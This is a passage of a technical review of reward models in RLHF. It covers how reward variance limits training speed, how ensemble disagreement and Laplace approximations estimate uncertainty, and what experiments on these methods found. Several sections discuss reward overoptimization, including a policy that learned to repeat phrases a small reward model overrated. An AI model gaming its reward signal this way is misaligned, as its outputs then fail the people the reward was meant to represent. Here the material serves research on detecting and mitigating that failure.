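where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y. Suppose a policy writes responses A and B about half the time each and writes a much better response C once in a million attempts. The reward is 0 for A and B and 1 for C. The deviation from the average is almost 0 for A and B, and C is too rare to contribute much. If the policy has one adjustable parameter for each response's probability, the gradient for C's parameter is π(C)(1 − π(C)), or about one in a million.

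The team found many prompts of this kind in three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark for training language models with reinforcement learning. Rewards for these prompts were low on average and barely varied, and training hardly improved them. Raising the temperature or the learning rate did not fix this adequately. Training first on example answers worked better, because it moved the policy toward responses with different rewards. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them. The reward function stayed the same, so the change in spread came from the policy.

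In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues extended this result from a single gradient to the whole course of training. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. They proved that

time for the expected reward to rise by a chosen amount ≥ C / V^(1/3).

C depends on the size of the increase, the length of the responses, how strongly the parameters affect the policy's outputs, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer, as long as C stays the same. The bound applies to any reward function with values between −1 and 1, including the true reward that the reward model is meant to approximate.

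The proof has three main steps:

1. A low reward variance makes the starting gradient small, by an extension of the 2023 theorem.
2. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins. The team showed that the higher derivatives are small as well, which limits this growth.
3. The policy's parameters therefore move slowly, and so does its expected reward under any reward function.

The argument does not depend on accuracy, the fraction of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. A second theorem uses this to compare two extreme reward models, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. The first model ranks every pair correctly but gives all responses scores between 0 and 1/T. The variance of its scores is at most 1/T², and training time grows at least in proportion to T, so increasing T can make training arbitrarily slow. The second model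 gives one excellent response a score of 1 and ranks nearly all the remaining pairs wrongly. Training with it can still be fast if the starting policy sometimes writes the excellent response.

A third theorem shows that the better reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose two responses, A and B, are both excellent. One reward model gives A a high score and every other response the same low score, and a second reward model does the same for B. A policy that often generates A and almost never generates B will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often generates B and almost never generates A.

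These theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps. The bound guarantees slow training when variance is low, but it does not guarantee fast training when variance is high. It holds even when the reward is a fixed formula, such as a count of words shared with a reference answer. Such a formula has no uncertainty, but its scores can have any amount of spread.

The team tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, replaced human judgment and defined the true reward. The team used ArmoRM to label comparisons between responses, then trained five reward models on different mixtures of these comparisons. In one mixture, all the comparisons were between responses from the starting policy. In the others, some or all were between existing responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but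 its scores were closer together. The team put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
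| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Each run trained the policy for six epochs, or passes through the training prompts, with three runs per reward model. The runs used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner, and the true reward could fall because of overoptimization.

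After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated with them at −0.76 and −0.28, respectively. The average of reward variance and overall accuracy best predicted the true reward, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlations for accuracy partly reflect the decision to include a perfectly accurate model with low variance.

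The five trained models also provide some evidence about how missing data affects spread. The model trained without any of the policy's responses had the least relevant data for scoring them, and its variance was half that of the model trained only on such responses. If a wide spread indicated uncertainty, we would expect the opposite. However, this experiment compares reward models on the same prompts, whereas the heuristic compares prompts under one reward model. The team also did not measure epistemic uncertainty.

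Multiplying the scores to widen their spread is not an easy way to speed up training. Razin and colleagues point out that when the variance is low, noise can dominate a gradient estimated from samples, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too. In preliminary experiments, rescaling the scores did not change the overall pattern.

GRPO rescales the scores by dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that with only two possible rewards, the limit on GRPO's gradient still grows with that standard deviation. With the continuous scores of a learned reward model, the division cancels a uniform compression of the scores, but *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that it also amplifies noise. For a given amount of noise in the rewards, halving the standard deviation quadruples the minimum error in the estimated gradient. The policy therefore still learns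 less reliably from prompts with a narrow spread.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it does not depend on variance in this way. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, even if the scores are almost identical.

In a further experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four publicly available reward models. The reward model that produced the largest increase in true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with every policy but the lowest score on RewardBench, a test of reward model accuracy (65.4, compared with 90.9 for the highest-scoring model). Training with it produced the largest increases in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward, because its rankings were too inaccurate.

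## How well does disagreement among an ensemble track what a reward model does not know?

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task from different random starting points, on different samples of the data, or both. Every member scores the same responses, so an ensemble shows how much the scores change from one plausible reward model to another. Ensemble disagreement is therefore a more direct estimate of epistemic uncertainty than ranking spread, but most ensembles are small and their members tend to make the same mistakes.

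### From several scores to one estimate

For a pair of responses, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Give the pair to all K members and record each member's reward margin, m₁ to m_K.
2. Average the margins. The mean, m̄, is the ensemble's prediction.
3. Compute the standard deviation, √(Σ(m_k − m̄)² / (K − 1)). This is the ensemble disagreement.

If five members give margins of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, the prediction is 1.5 and the disagreement is 0.79.

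*RewardUQ* applies the same formulas to the scores of single responses. This works only if the scores are centered, because each ensemble member's scores include an arbitrary constant that would otherwise count as disagreement.

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured the size of this effect on the four parts of RewardBench. They computed the variance, across ten reward models, of the preferred response's score and of its margin over the rejected response.

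| Part of RewardBench | Average variance of the score | Average variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The margin between the two scores had between 2% and 56% of the variance of a single score. It would have had twice the variance if their errors were independent and equally large, so most of the variation in the raw scores cancels in the subtraction. Chat prompts have the lowest variance of the four sets in raw scores but the highest in margins, so a developer who ranked the sets by raw-score variance would put the most uncertain one last.

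Developers can remove the constant from each member's scores by comparing margins or by subtracting the member's average score over the responses to the same prompt. They can also measure the variance of the predicted choice probabilities, which depend only on margins. Subtracting one overall average from each member does not solve the problem, because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The centering penalty in *RewardUQ*, (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², acts only on the training pairs, so it does not guarantee centered scores on new prompts.

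### Ways to build the members

The most resource-intensive method trains K complete reward models with different random seeds. Some developers also use bootstrapping, which gives each model its own random sample of the comparisons. Each model can learn different internal features, but storage and computation grow in proportion to K. One reward model based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B takes up 9.34 gigabytes, so ten take up more than 90.

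Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters to train by freezing the pretrained weights and training small matrices, called adapters, that modify them. Each ensemble member has its own adapters and output layer, so members can still differ at every layer of the network.

The method that takes the least compute runs one frozen network, the backbone, and passes its output to K small networks called heads. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used ten heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on top of the language model Gemini Nano. Heads trained on the same features and comparisons tend to converge on the same answer. To keep some variety, Dwaracherla and colleagues penalized each head for moving away from its random initial weights. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty, and found that head ensembles work better on a backbone already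 trained as a reward model.

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, z, that selects one of many plausible reward functions. The ten heads above are a simple example, with z running from 1 to 10. Asghari and colleagues built a larger one with 100 members, each with two parts:

- A prior network, which has random weights that never change.
- A differential network, which trains on the comparisons so that the sum of the two outputs fits them.

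Suppose the prior networks of two ensemble members give margins of 2 and −1 for a pair of responses. If the labels imply a margin of 1, training moves the differential networks toward −1 and 2, and both members predict 1. For a pair unlike anything in the training data, training hasn't taught the differential networks to cancel the priors, so the disagreement from the priors remains.

A separate head provides the ordinary reward estimate. Training this head also updates the backbone, but the backbone stays frozen while the differential networks train. Together, the added parts increase the parameter count by less than 5%. Asghari and colleagues measure uncertainty about a pair as the variance of the predicted choice probability across the 100 ensemble members.

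In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. Among sixteen sampled responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." These pairs come from the initial network, before it had learned from any comparisons. The variance could only come from random networks applied to the backbone's features, so at that stage it measured how differently the backbone represents two responses. It begins to reflect what the network has learned from the labels only as training proceeds.

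Dwaracherla and colleagues scored predictions for several labels together to test whether their ten heads gave meaningful uncertainty estimates. For example, on each of two nearly identical questions about marine salvage, half the members might give the first answer a 90% chance of winning while the other half give it 10%. The ensemble then predicts 50% for each label alone, but a 41% chance that both labels favor the first answer (the average of 0.81 and 0.01). A single model that predicts 50% for each label gives only 25%. If similar questions tend to get similar labels, the ensemble's joint prediction is better.

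After training on 40,000 simulated comparisons, the ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting labels jointly. The researchers called this a sanity check. The result is averaged over many questions, so it does not show whether the members disagree most on the pairs where their predictions are worst.

### Too few members

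A standard deviation computed from a few ensemble members is a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed, the variance estimate from K members has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is about 71% for an ensemble of five.

| Members | Relative error of the variance estimate |
|---|---|
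| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 42 | 22% |
| 100 | 14% |

If two prompts have the same epistemic uncertainty, a five-member ensemble will still give one of them more than twice the estimated variance of the other about half the time. A ranking of prompts by a small ensemble's disagreement is therefore partly due to chance. With 100 members, a twofold difference would almost never arise by chance. Ensembles that large are more practical with heads than with complete models, because heads take less compute.

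### Errors that all members share

Adding members does not help with mistakes that they have in common. Let σ² be the variance of each member's error and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, relate these to the ensemble's error and to its disagreement:

variance of the mean's error = σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

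expected variance across members = σ²(1 − ρ), when the calculation divides by K − 1.

The table sets σ² to 1.

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean, 5 members | Error variance of the mean, 100 members | Expected variance across members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

From the top row to the bottom, the ensemble's prediction gets worse while its members agree more. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the members are right, although high disagreement is good evidence that at least some of them are wrong.

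The same formula gives the number of independent members that would be as accurate as the ensemble, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that when the correlation ρ is positive, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the ensemble. At ρ = 0.4, even a thousand members are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine language models acting as judges, making them equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. The judges were different general language models prompted for the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations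 between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and members of a reward model ensemble usually have even more in common. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model overestimate the same top-ranked responses.

Ensemble members can make the same errors because of missing data or biased labels. Members that start from the same pretrained model may extrapolate in the same way to topics with few comparisons. More comparisons would correct those errors, so this is epistemic uncertainty that their disagreement does not reflect. Members may also learn the same bias from the labels, for example if hurried annotators preferred longer answers, and more labels from those annotators would reinforce it.

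Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can recover an error that all members share. If every member overrates a response by 1 point, the scores are the same as if the response were 1 point better and no member had overrated it. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about quality, such as human labels or an independent judge.

Errors in the outside evidence can also look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. If a judge underrates a response by 1 point, every member will seem to overrate it by 1 point. Afrin and Shihab show that a second source of evidence with independent errors can remove this effect. They recommend pairing sources that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models might share errors.

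### The summarization experiments of 2022

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) directly tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks error. The language models had 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To make each ensemble member, Gleave and Irving copied a pretrained model, replaced its last layer with a random one and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. They bootstrapped the data by randomly giving each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, separately for each member.

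The comparisons came from an existing dataset of Reddit post summaries, with about 93,000 for training and 51,000 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons of news summaries tested how well the results carried over to a different kind of text.

Their first experiment was on active learning. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to label, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared four ways of choosing:

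- Random selection.
- The comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%, which is the small-margin rule.
- The comparison with the highest variance in predicted probability across the members.
- Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and then the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.

None of the other three significantly beat random selection in five runs with the 417-million-parameter model. Earlier researchers had found that a similar variance rule helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games they tested.

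The small-margin rule probably failed because the labels are noisy. Even a reward model of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with the human labels on only 62% of the test comparisons. Many near-ties were probably comparisons on which people disagree, and a model learns little from another label on those. Ensemble variance is supposed to exclude this aleatoric uncertainty, so its failure was more surprising. The variance estimates could have been poor, or the comparisons could all have been about equally informative, in which case no selection rule would have helped.

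To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment with synthetic labels. They trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels at random from those probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset. They therefore knew exactly how noisy each label was, and biased labels could not cause errors.

The ensemble's error on each comparison was the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between its prediction and the true probabilities. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in any setting. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most 13% of the variation in the ranking of errors. Larger models did slightly better, and bootstrapping made no significant difference.

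A correlation of 0.36 is better than it sounds, because even perfect uncertainty estimates would not reach 1. If the errors on two comparisons are normally distributed around 0, and the second has twice the standard deviation of the first, the second error will be larger only 70% of the time. Gleave and Irving did not estimate the highest achievable correlation, so it is unclear how close the ensemble came to it. Their active learning result does not depend on that maximum, but it comes from a single task and used only existing pairs. Newly written pairs might have been more informative.

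The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated throughout. This calibration concerns total uncertainty, which a model can estimate correctly without distinguishing between the uncertainty that more data would remove and the uncertainty that would remain.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested training several pretrained models, and also thought, based on the upward trend, that thousands of members might be enough. The second suggestion looks doubtful given the formulas above. With 42 members, the variance estimate already has a relative error of only about 22%, so removing the remaining noise would probably improve the correlation only slightly, and it would not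 reduce the errors the members share.

### Ten heads trained on the same data

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built an ensemble whose members have far more in common. They partly trained one Gemma-2B reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, added nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained all ten heads on the same data. Each head is a weighted sum of 2,048 features, so the ensemble has 20,480 trainable parameters.

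The heads still disagreed. The variance of a single response's score across heads was above 3 on typical RewardBench prompts. The margins between responses also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences in what the heads had learned about preferences.

This shows that identical data does not lead to identical reward models, but the study did not compare disagreement with error. Some of the disagreement may also be left over from the random starting weights, because Banerjee and colleagues trained the heads for only half a pass through the data. Each head is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the training loss has no separate minima where different heads could settle. With enough training, the heads would agree wherever the comparisons determine the answer. Longer training might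 therefore have removed some of the disagreement without any new comparisons.

Agreement among such heads is also hard to interpret. The variance of 0.09 for reasoning margins in the earlier table could equally mean that the ten models had learned to judge reasoning well or that they relied on the same features and made the same mistakes.

### Evidence from world models

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) looks more closely at how shared features affect disagreement, using world models from robotics. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, and some place a small trained predictor on top of a frozen image encoder, much as reward heads sit on a frozen backbone. The paper trains three such predictors on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and compares their disagreement with the actual error in the block's predicted position.

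Disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.56 for predictions one step ahead in situations like those in the training data. Controlling for how far the block moved lowered the correlation to 0.41, since fast-moving scenes are harder to predict and also produce more disagreement. When the predictors worked from their own earlier predictions, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world. Making the floor slippery raised the error to 2.79 times its normal level but lowered disagreement to 0.77 times normal. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal.

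Khan and Šiljak found that the predictors made little use of the block's motion. Each predictor receives three frames, so it could work out how the block is moving. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one removed all signs of motion but changed the error by only a few percent, even on the slippery floor. A simple classifier could often detect from the same features that the floor had changed, so the encoder was not the obstacle. All three predictors had learned to do without the block's motion, which left them no basis for disagreeing about it. Khan and Šiljak therefore do not expect more varied starting weights to help.

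This mechanism could affect reward models too. Suppose almost all the citations in the training comparisons were real, so none of the ensemble's heads learned to use signs of whether a cited source exists. If the policy then starts to invent sources, all the heads will overrate those responses, and their disagreement will not rise. Unfamiliar wording or formatting might raise disagreement even where the scores are accurate. Prior networks would help only if the backbone's features distinguish real sources from invented ones.

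Disagreement may also be less reliable on responses far from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement among five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their error on data from a policy carrying out its task, but only 0.027 on data from random actions. Training a policy also moves its responses away from those that annotators compared, but tests would be needed to show whether the correlation falls as sharply for reward model ensembles.

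The decline over 15 steps does not carry over directly to reward models, because it arises from a world model's predictions becoming its next inputs, while a reward model scores a finished response once. The correlations do not transfer either. Khan and Šiljak tested one task, with three predictors trained for about 5% of the original model's training steps. Their simulator also has exactly one correct outcome for each action, whereas human preferences are noisy, which makes epistemic uncertainty harder to isolate. Ensemble members with every layer fine-tuned, as in Gleave and Irving's experiments, can at least learn features that a frozen backbone does not provide.

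## How do Laplace approximations estimate uncertainty?

A Laplace approximation estimates epistemic uncertainty from a single trained reward model. It measures how much the model's parameters can change before the model fits the training comparisons noticeably worse. If a parameter can change a lot with little effect on the fit, the comparisons do not determine its value precisely, and any prediction that relies on it is uncertain.

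The simplest Laplace approximation varies only the weights, w, of the reward model's last layer. A frozen backbone turns each prompt-response pair into a list of features, z, and a linear head computes the score as a weighted sum of them, r = wᵀz. The reward margin between two responses with features z and z′ is wᵀ(z − z′).

### From the training loss to a standard deviation

Let u_i be the features of the chosen response in comparison i minus the features of the rejected one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the calculation for a reward model trained on comparisons. It has four steps:

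1. Find the weights w* that minimize L(w) = Σ −log sigmoid(wᵀu_i) + (λ/2)‖w‖². The last term penalizes large weights. It amounts to a prior assumption that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ.
2. Compute the curvature of the loss at w*, which is a matrix known as the Hessian: H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) u_i u_iᵀ + λI. Here p_i is the predicted probability of the recorded choice and I is the identity matrix.
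3. Replace the loss near w* with L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). There is no linear term because the slope is 0 at the minimum. The plausibility of any weights w is proportional to e^(−L(w)), so this quadratic gives a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹.
4. Read off the uncertainty of a margin: standard deviation = √((z − z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z′)).

Each term in the sum for H is the Fisher information from one comparison, which Shen and colleagues used to choose pairs for labeling. H therefore measures how much information the training data provide about each combination of features. The labels affect H only through w*, so before anyone labels a new comparison, a developer can estimate how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

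### Equal margins, unequal uncertainty

Suppose a reward head has two features, both with a weight of 2, and H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. With λ = 0.1, H could have these entries if the responses differed by 1 in only the first feature in about 950 comparisons, and by 1 in only the second feature in nine. If annotators chose the response with more of the second feature in eight of those nine comparisons, that feature's fitted weight would be close to 2.

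| Feature difference | Margin | Standard deviation | Predicted choice, two standard deviations either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.1 | 86% to 90% |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1.0 | 50% to 98% |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1.0 | 12% to 88% |

The first two pairs have the same ranking spread, but the second pair's uncertainty is ten times larger. The third pair has a spread of 0, which could be mistaken for a tie, but its margin is as uncertain as the second pair's. The spread depends only on the weights, while the standard deviation also depends on which comparisons the annotators made.

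Ono and colleagues apply the same formula to groups of responses in a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score but does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of two, the advantages are plus and minus half the margin, so the first two pairs in the table both have advantages of 1 and −1. Under the Gaussian, the probability that the sign is wrong is practically zero for the first pair and 2.3% for the second.

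### Why single scores mislead

A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, cancels out of every u_i, so its entry in H is just λ.

If we add such a feature to the example, with a value of 1 for every response, its weight has a variance of 1/λ = 10. The score of a response with features (1, 0, 1) then has a standard deviation of 3.16, and the score of one with features (0, 1, 1) has a standard deviation of 3.32. The tenfold difference has almost disappeared because most of the uncertainty in both scores comes from a weight that has no effect on the ranking. The margins in the table still have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.

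*RewardUQ* nevertheless computes the uncertainty of each score separately, as √(zᵀH⁻¹z). It also leaves the factors p_i(1 − p_i) out of H, so that H can be updated one comparison at a time during active learning. A comparison with a margin of 3 therefore counts as much as one with a margin of 0, although it carries about a fifth of the information. Despite these simplifications, the Bayesian linear head did best in most of the paper's settings.

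### Extending the method to adapters

Laplace-LoRA covers the adapter weights throughout the network as well as the output layer. The score is no longer a weighted sum of fixed features, so the method approximates it with a straight line around the trained weights θ*:

r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ*(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ*),

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights. The gradient then takes the place of the feature vector. The variance of a score is gᵀH⁻¹g, and the variance of a margin is (g − g′)ᵀH⁻¹(g − g′).

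The difficulty is the size of H. In a seven-billion-parameter model with 3,584 features per layer, one rank-8 adapter matrix can have 28,672 weights, so its part of H would have 822 million entries. Laplace-LoRA approximates this part as a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two smaller ones. Here the smaller matrices would be 3,584 × 3,584 and 8 × 8, with fewer than 13 million entries in total. Even these take a lot of memory, so the method compresses them further, as Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. Laplace-LoRA also has to run backpropagation on each new input to obtain the gradient.

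### Penalizing uncertain responses in best-of-n sampling

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used Laplace-LoRA to try to reduce reward overoptimization. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a large reward model. Theirs had seven billion parameters, and other researchers had trained it on human preferences. The policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, generated two responses to each training prompt, and the large reward model chose the better one. Yang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices, then applied the Laplace approximation to it.

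They illustrate the problem with a policy trained for too long against a small reward model. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy repeated phrases about ensuring compliance and quality. The small model scored this response 7.1, and the large one scored it −0.9.

To discourage such choices, Yang and colleagues tried two penalties:

- score − k × standard deviation
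- score − k × variance

With k = 1, a score with a variance of 0.25 loses 0.5 under the first penalty and 0.25 under the second. A score with a variance of 4 loses 2 under the first and 4 under the second. The variance penalty therefore subtracts less than the first penalty when uncertainty is small and more when it is large. The main experiments used values of k from 1 to 10, and further tests went up to 30.

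The policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Yang and colleagues used this one set to calculate the expected result of best-of-n sampling for different values of n. They measured selection strength as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 8.4 for n = 12,500.

Without a penalty, the small model's score for the selected response kept rising with n, but the large model's score eventually fell. With either penalty, the large model scored the selected responses higher. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have been slightly better when n was small. With larger values of k, the standard deviation penalty deteriorated more. The paper presents these results as curves, with no table of scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

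Yang and colleagues took the growing penalty at large n as a promising sign that the uncertainty estimates were working. But a high-scoring response can have high variance just because its features are large. With a linear head, doubling all of a response's features doubles both its score and the score's standard deviation, whether or not the score is wrong. The improvement in the large model's scores is better evidence, although the paper does not compare the estimated variance with each score's actual error.

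The penalties also use the variance of single scores. In the example with three features, the shared feature adds 10 to the variance of each response's score. A variance penalty subtracts the same extra amount from both scores, so the shared feature does not affect the choice. A standard deviation penalty with k = 1 would differ by only 0.15 between the two responses, compared with 0.9 without the shared feature.

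Averaging several small reward models clearly improved on using a single one, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved results further. For M models, the penalty uses the sum of their variances divided by M². If five models each have a variance of 1, the result is 0.2, even when their average scores are far apart. The penalty therefore ignores disagreement between the models, which could have helped detect errors that a single Laplace approximation misses.

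### Choosing comparisons with a last-layer approximation

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used a Laplace approximation to decide which responses an annotator should compare. They applied it only to the reward model's final layer, which had about 512 parameters, so they could compute the Hessian H exactly. A Hessian over all the model's parameters would have been too large to store, and they would have had to recompute it as the dataset grew.

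For each prompt, the policy writes several candidate responses. The method draws a random score for each from its Gaussian and picks the candidate with the highest draw. It then chooses a rival by combining two criteria:

- A sparring score favors rivals that the reward model expects to do well.
- A variance score favors rivals whose chance of losing to the first candidate is most uncertain.

A setting α controls the balance, from variance only at 0 to sparring only at 1.

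Cercola and colleagues tested this with a policy and reward model based on Pythia-70M, using prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Another reward model, PairRM, acted as the annotator. The table gives the trained reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. The baseline used two randomly sampled responses per prompt.

| Selection rule | 1,400 comparisons, average of three runs | 3,500 comparisons, one run |
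|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0 (variance) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| α = 1 (sparring) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every setting beat random pairs, by up to 3.6 percentage points with the smaller budget and 8.6 with the larger one. But it is unclear from these results whether the variance identified the most informative pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, choosing the rival by variance alone did worst of the five settings, and ignoring the variance criterion did best. Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model has enough data. Much of the gain may also have come from comparing strong candidates. The study did not test selecting pairs by margin or ensemble disagreement, which could have helped settle this.

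The approximation also covered only the 512 or so parameters in the head, although training updated the last two layers, which have about six million parameters.

### What the curvature leaves out

A Laplace approximation describes the plausible models around one solution. In the earlier salvage example, the plausible reward models fall into two groups that predict opposite margins. A Gaussian around one group could have a small standard deviation and miss the other group. This cannot happen with a linear head on fixed features, but it can when the adapters or the backbone vary. An ensemble has some chance of finding both groups.

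Fixing the backbone can also hide uncertainty. If the backbone gives the same features to a response with a real citation and one with an invented citation, then z − z′ = 0, so the margin and its standard deviation are both 0. The method then reports a tie with no uncertainty. More generally, Ono and colleagues prove that a reward margin or advantage is at least as sensitive to small changes in all the parameters as to small changes in the head alone. In *RewardUQ*, the Bayesian linear head and head ensembles both did worse on a general-purpose backbone than methods that also trained the layers below the head.

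The prior matters most where data are scarcest. For a combination of features that no comparison covers, the standard deviation of the weight is 1/√λ. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it from 3.2 to 10, even though the data are the same. The largest uncertainties can therefore reflect the developer's choice of λ.

The compute and memory a Laplace approximation needs depend heavily on how many parameters it covers. Hahami and colleagues note that a last-layer version needs one ordinary forward pass and a matrix calculation that grows with the square of the number of features. For 2,048 features, that is about four million multiplications, very few compared with running the language model. Laplace-LoRA takes far more memory than the last-layer version.

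### Recent tests and alternatives

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026) compared Laplace-LoRA with ensembles and newer Bayesian methods on question answering. Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's, and its performance varied between datasets. In an active learning test that added ten labels per round, it was the only Bayesian method that did not improve the predicted probabilities. The team suspects that so few labels gave a poor estimate of the curvature. The same problem could affect active learning on preferences, which also begins with few labels.

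The method did better on medical images with added noise, where it gave less confident wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning did. But temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidence with a single number, was also competitive. None of these tests involved reward models.

Developers often lack the training data behind a downloaded reward model, so Ono and colleagues replaced H with a simpler measure. They divide the size of each response's advantage by the distance between its features and the group's average features. The result is the size of the smallest change to the head that could reverse the advantage's sign. Training gives less weight to responses when this change is small.

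This measure gives the first two pairs in the earlier table the same value, 2, because both have an advantage of 1 and a feature distance of 0.5. It treats every direction in feature space as equally well known, which is the assumption H was meant to replace.

The new method still worked well in training. Ono and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to compare its summaries with human ones. The policy's win rate was 21.0% with ordinary training and 60.0% with the new method. AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty with a matrix built from the training data, reached 47.0%. The new method also beat AdvPO in five other combinations of model and task, by 1 to 13 percentage points. However, AdvPO differs from the new method in more than its matrix, and Ono and colleagues did not test their method with H.

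Weighting responses by the size of their advantage alone reached 54.3%, so most of the gain came from giving less weight to responses that scored close to the group's average. A given error in the reward model is more likely to reverse a small advantage than a large one, so score differences can help decide which updates to trust even if the likely size of the error is unknown.

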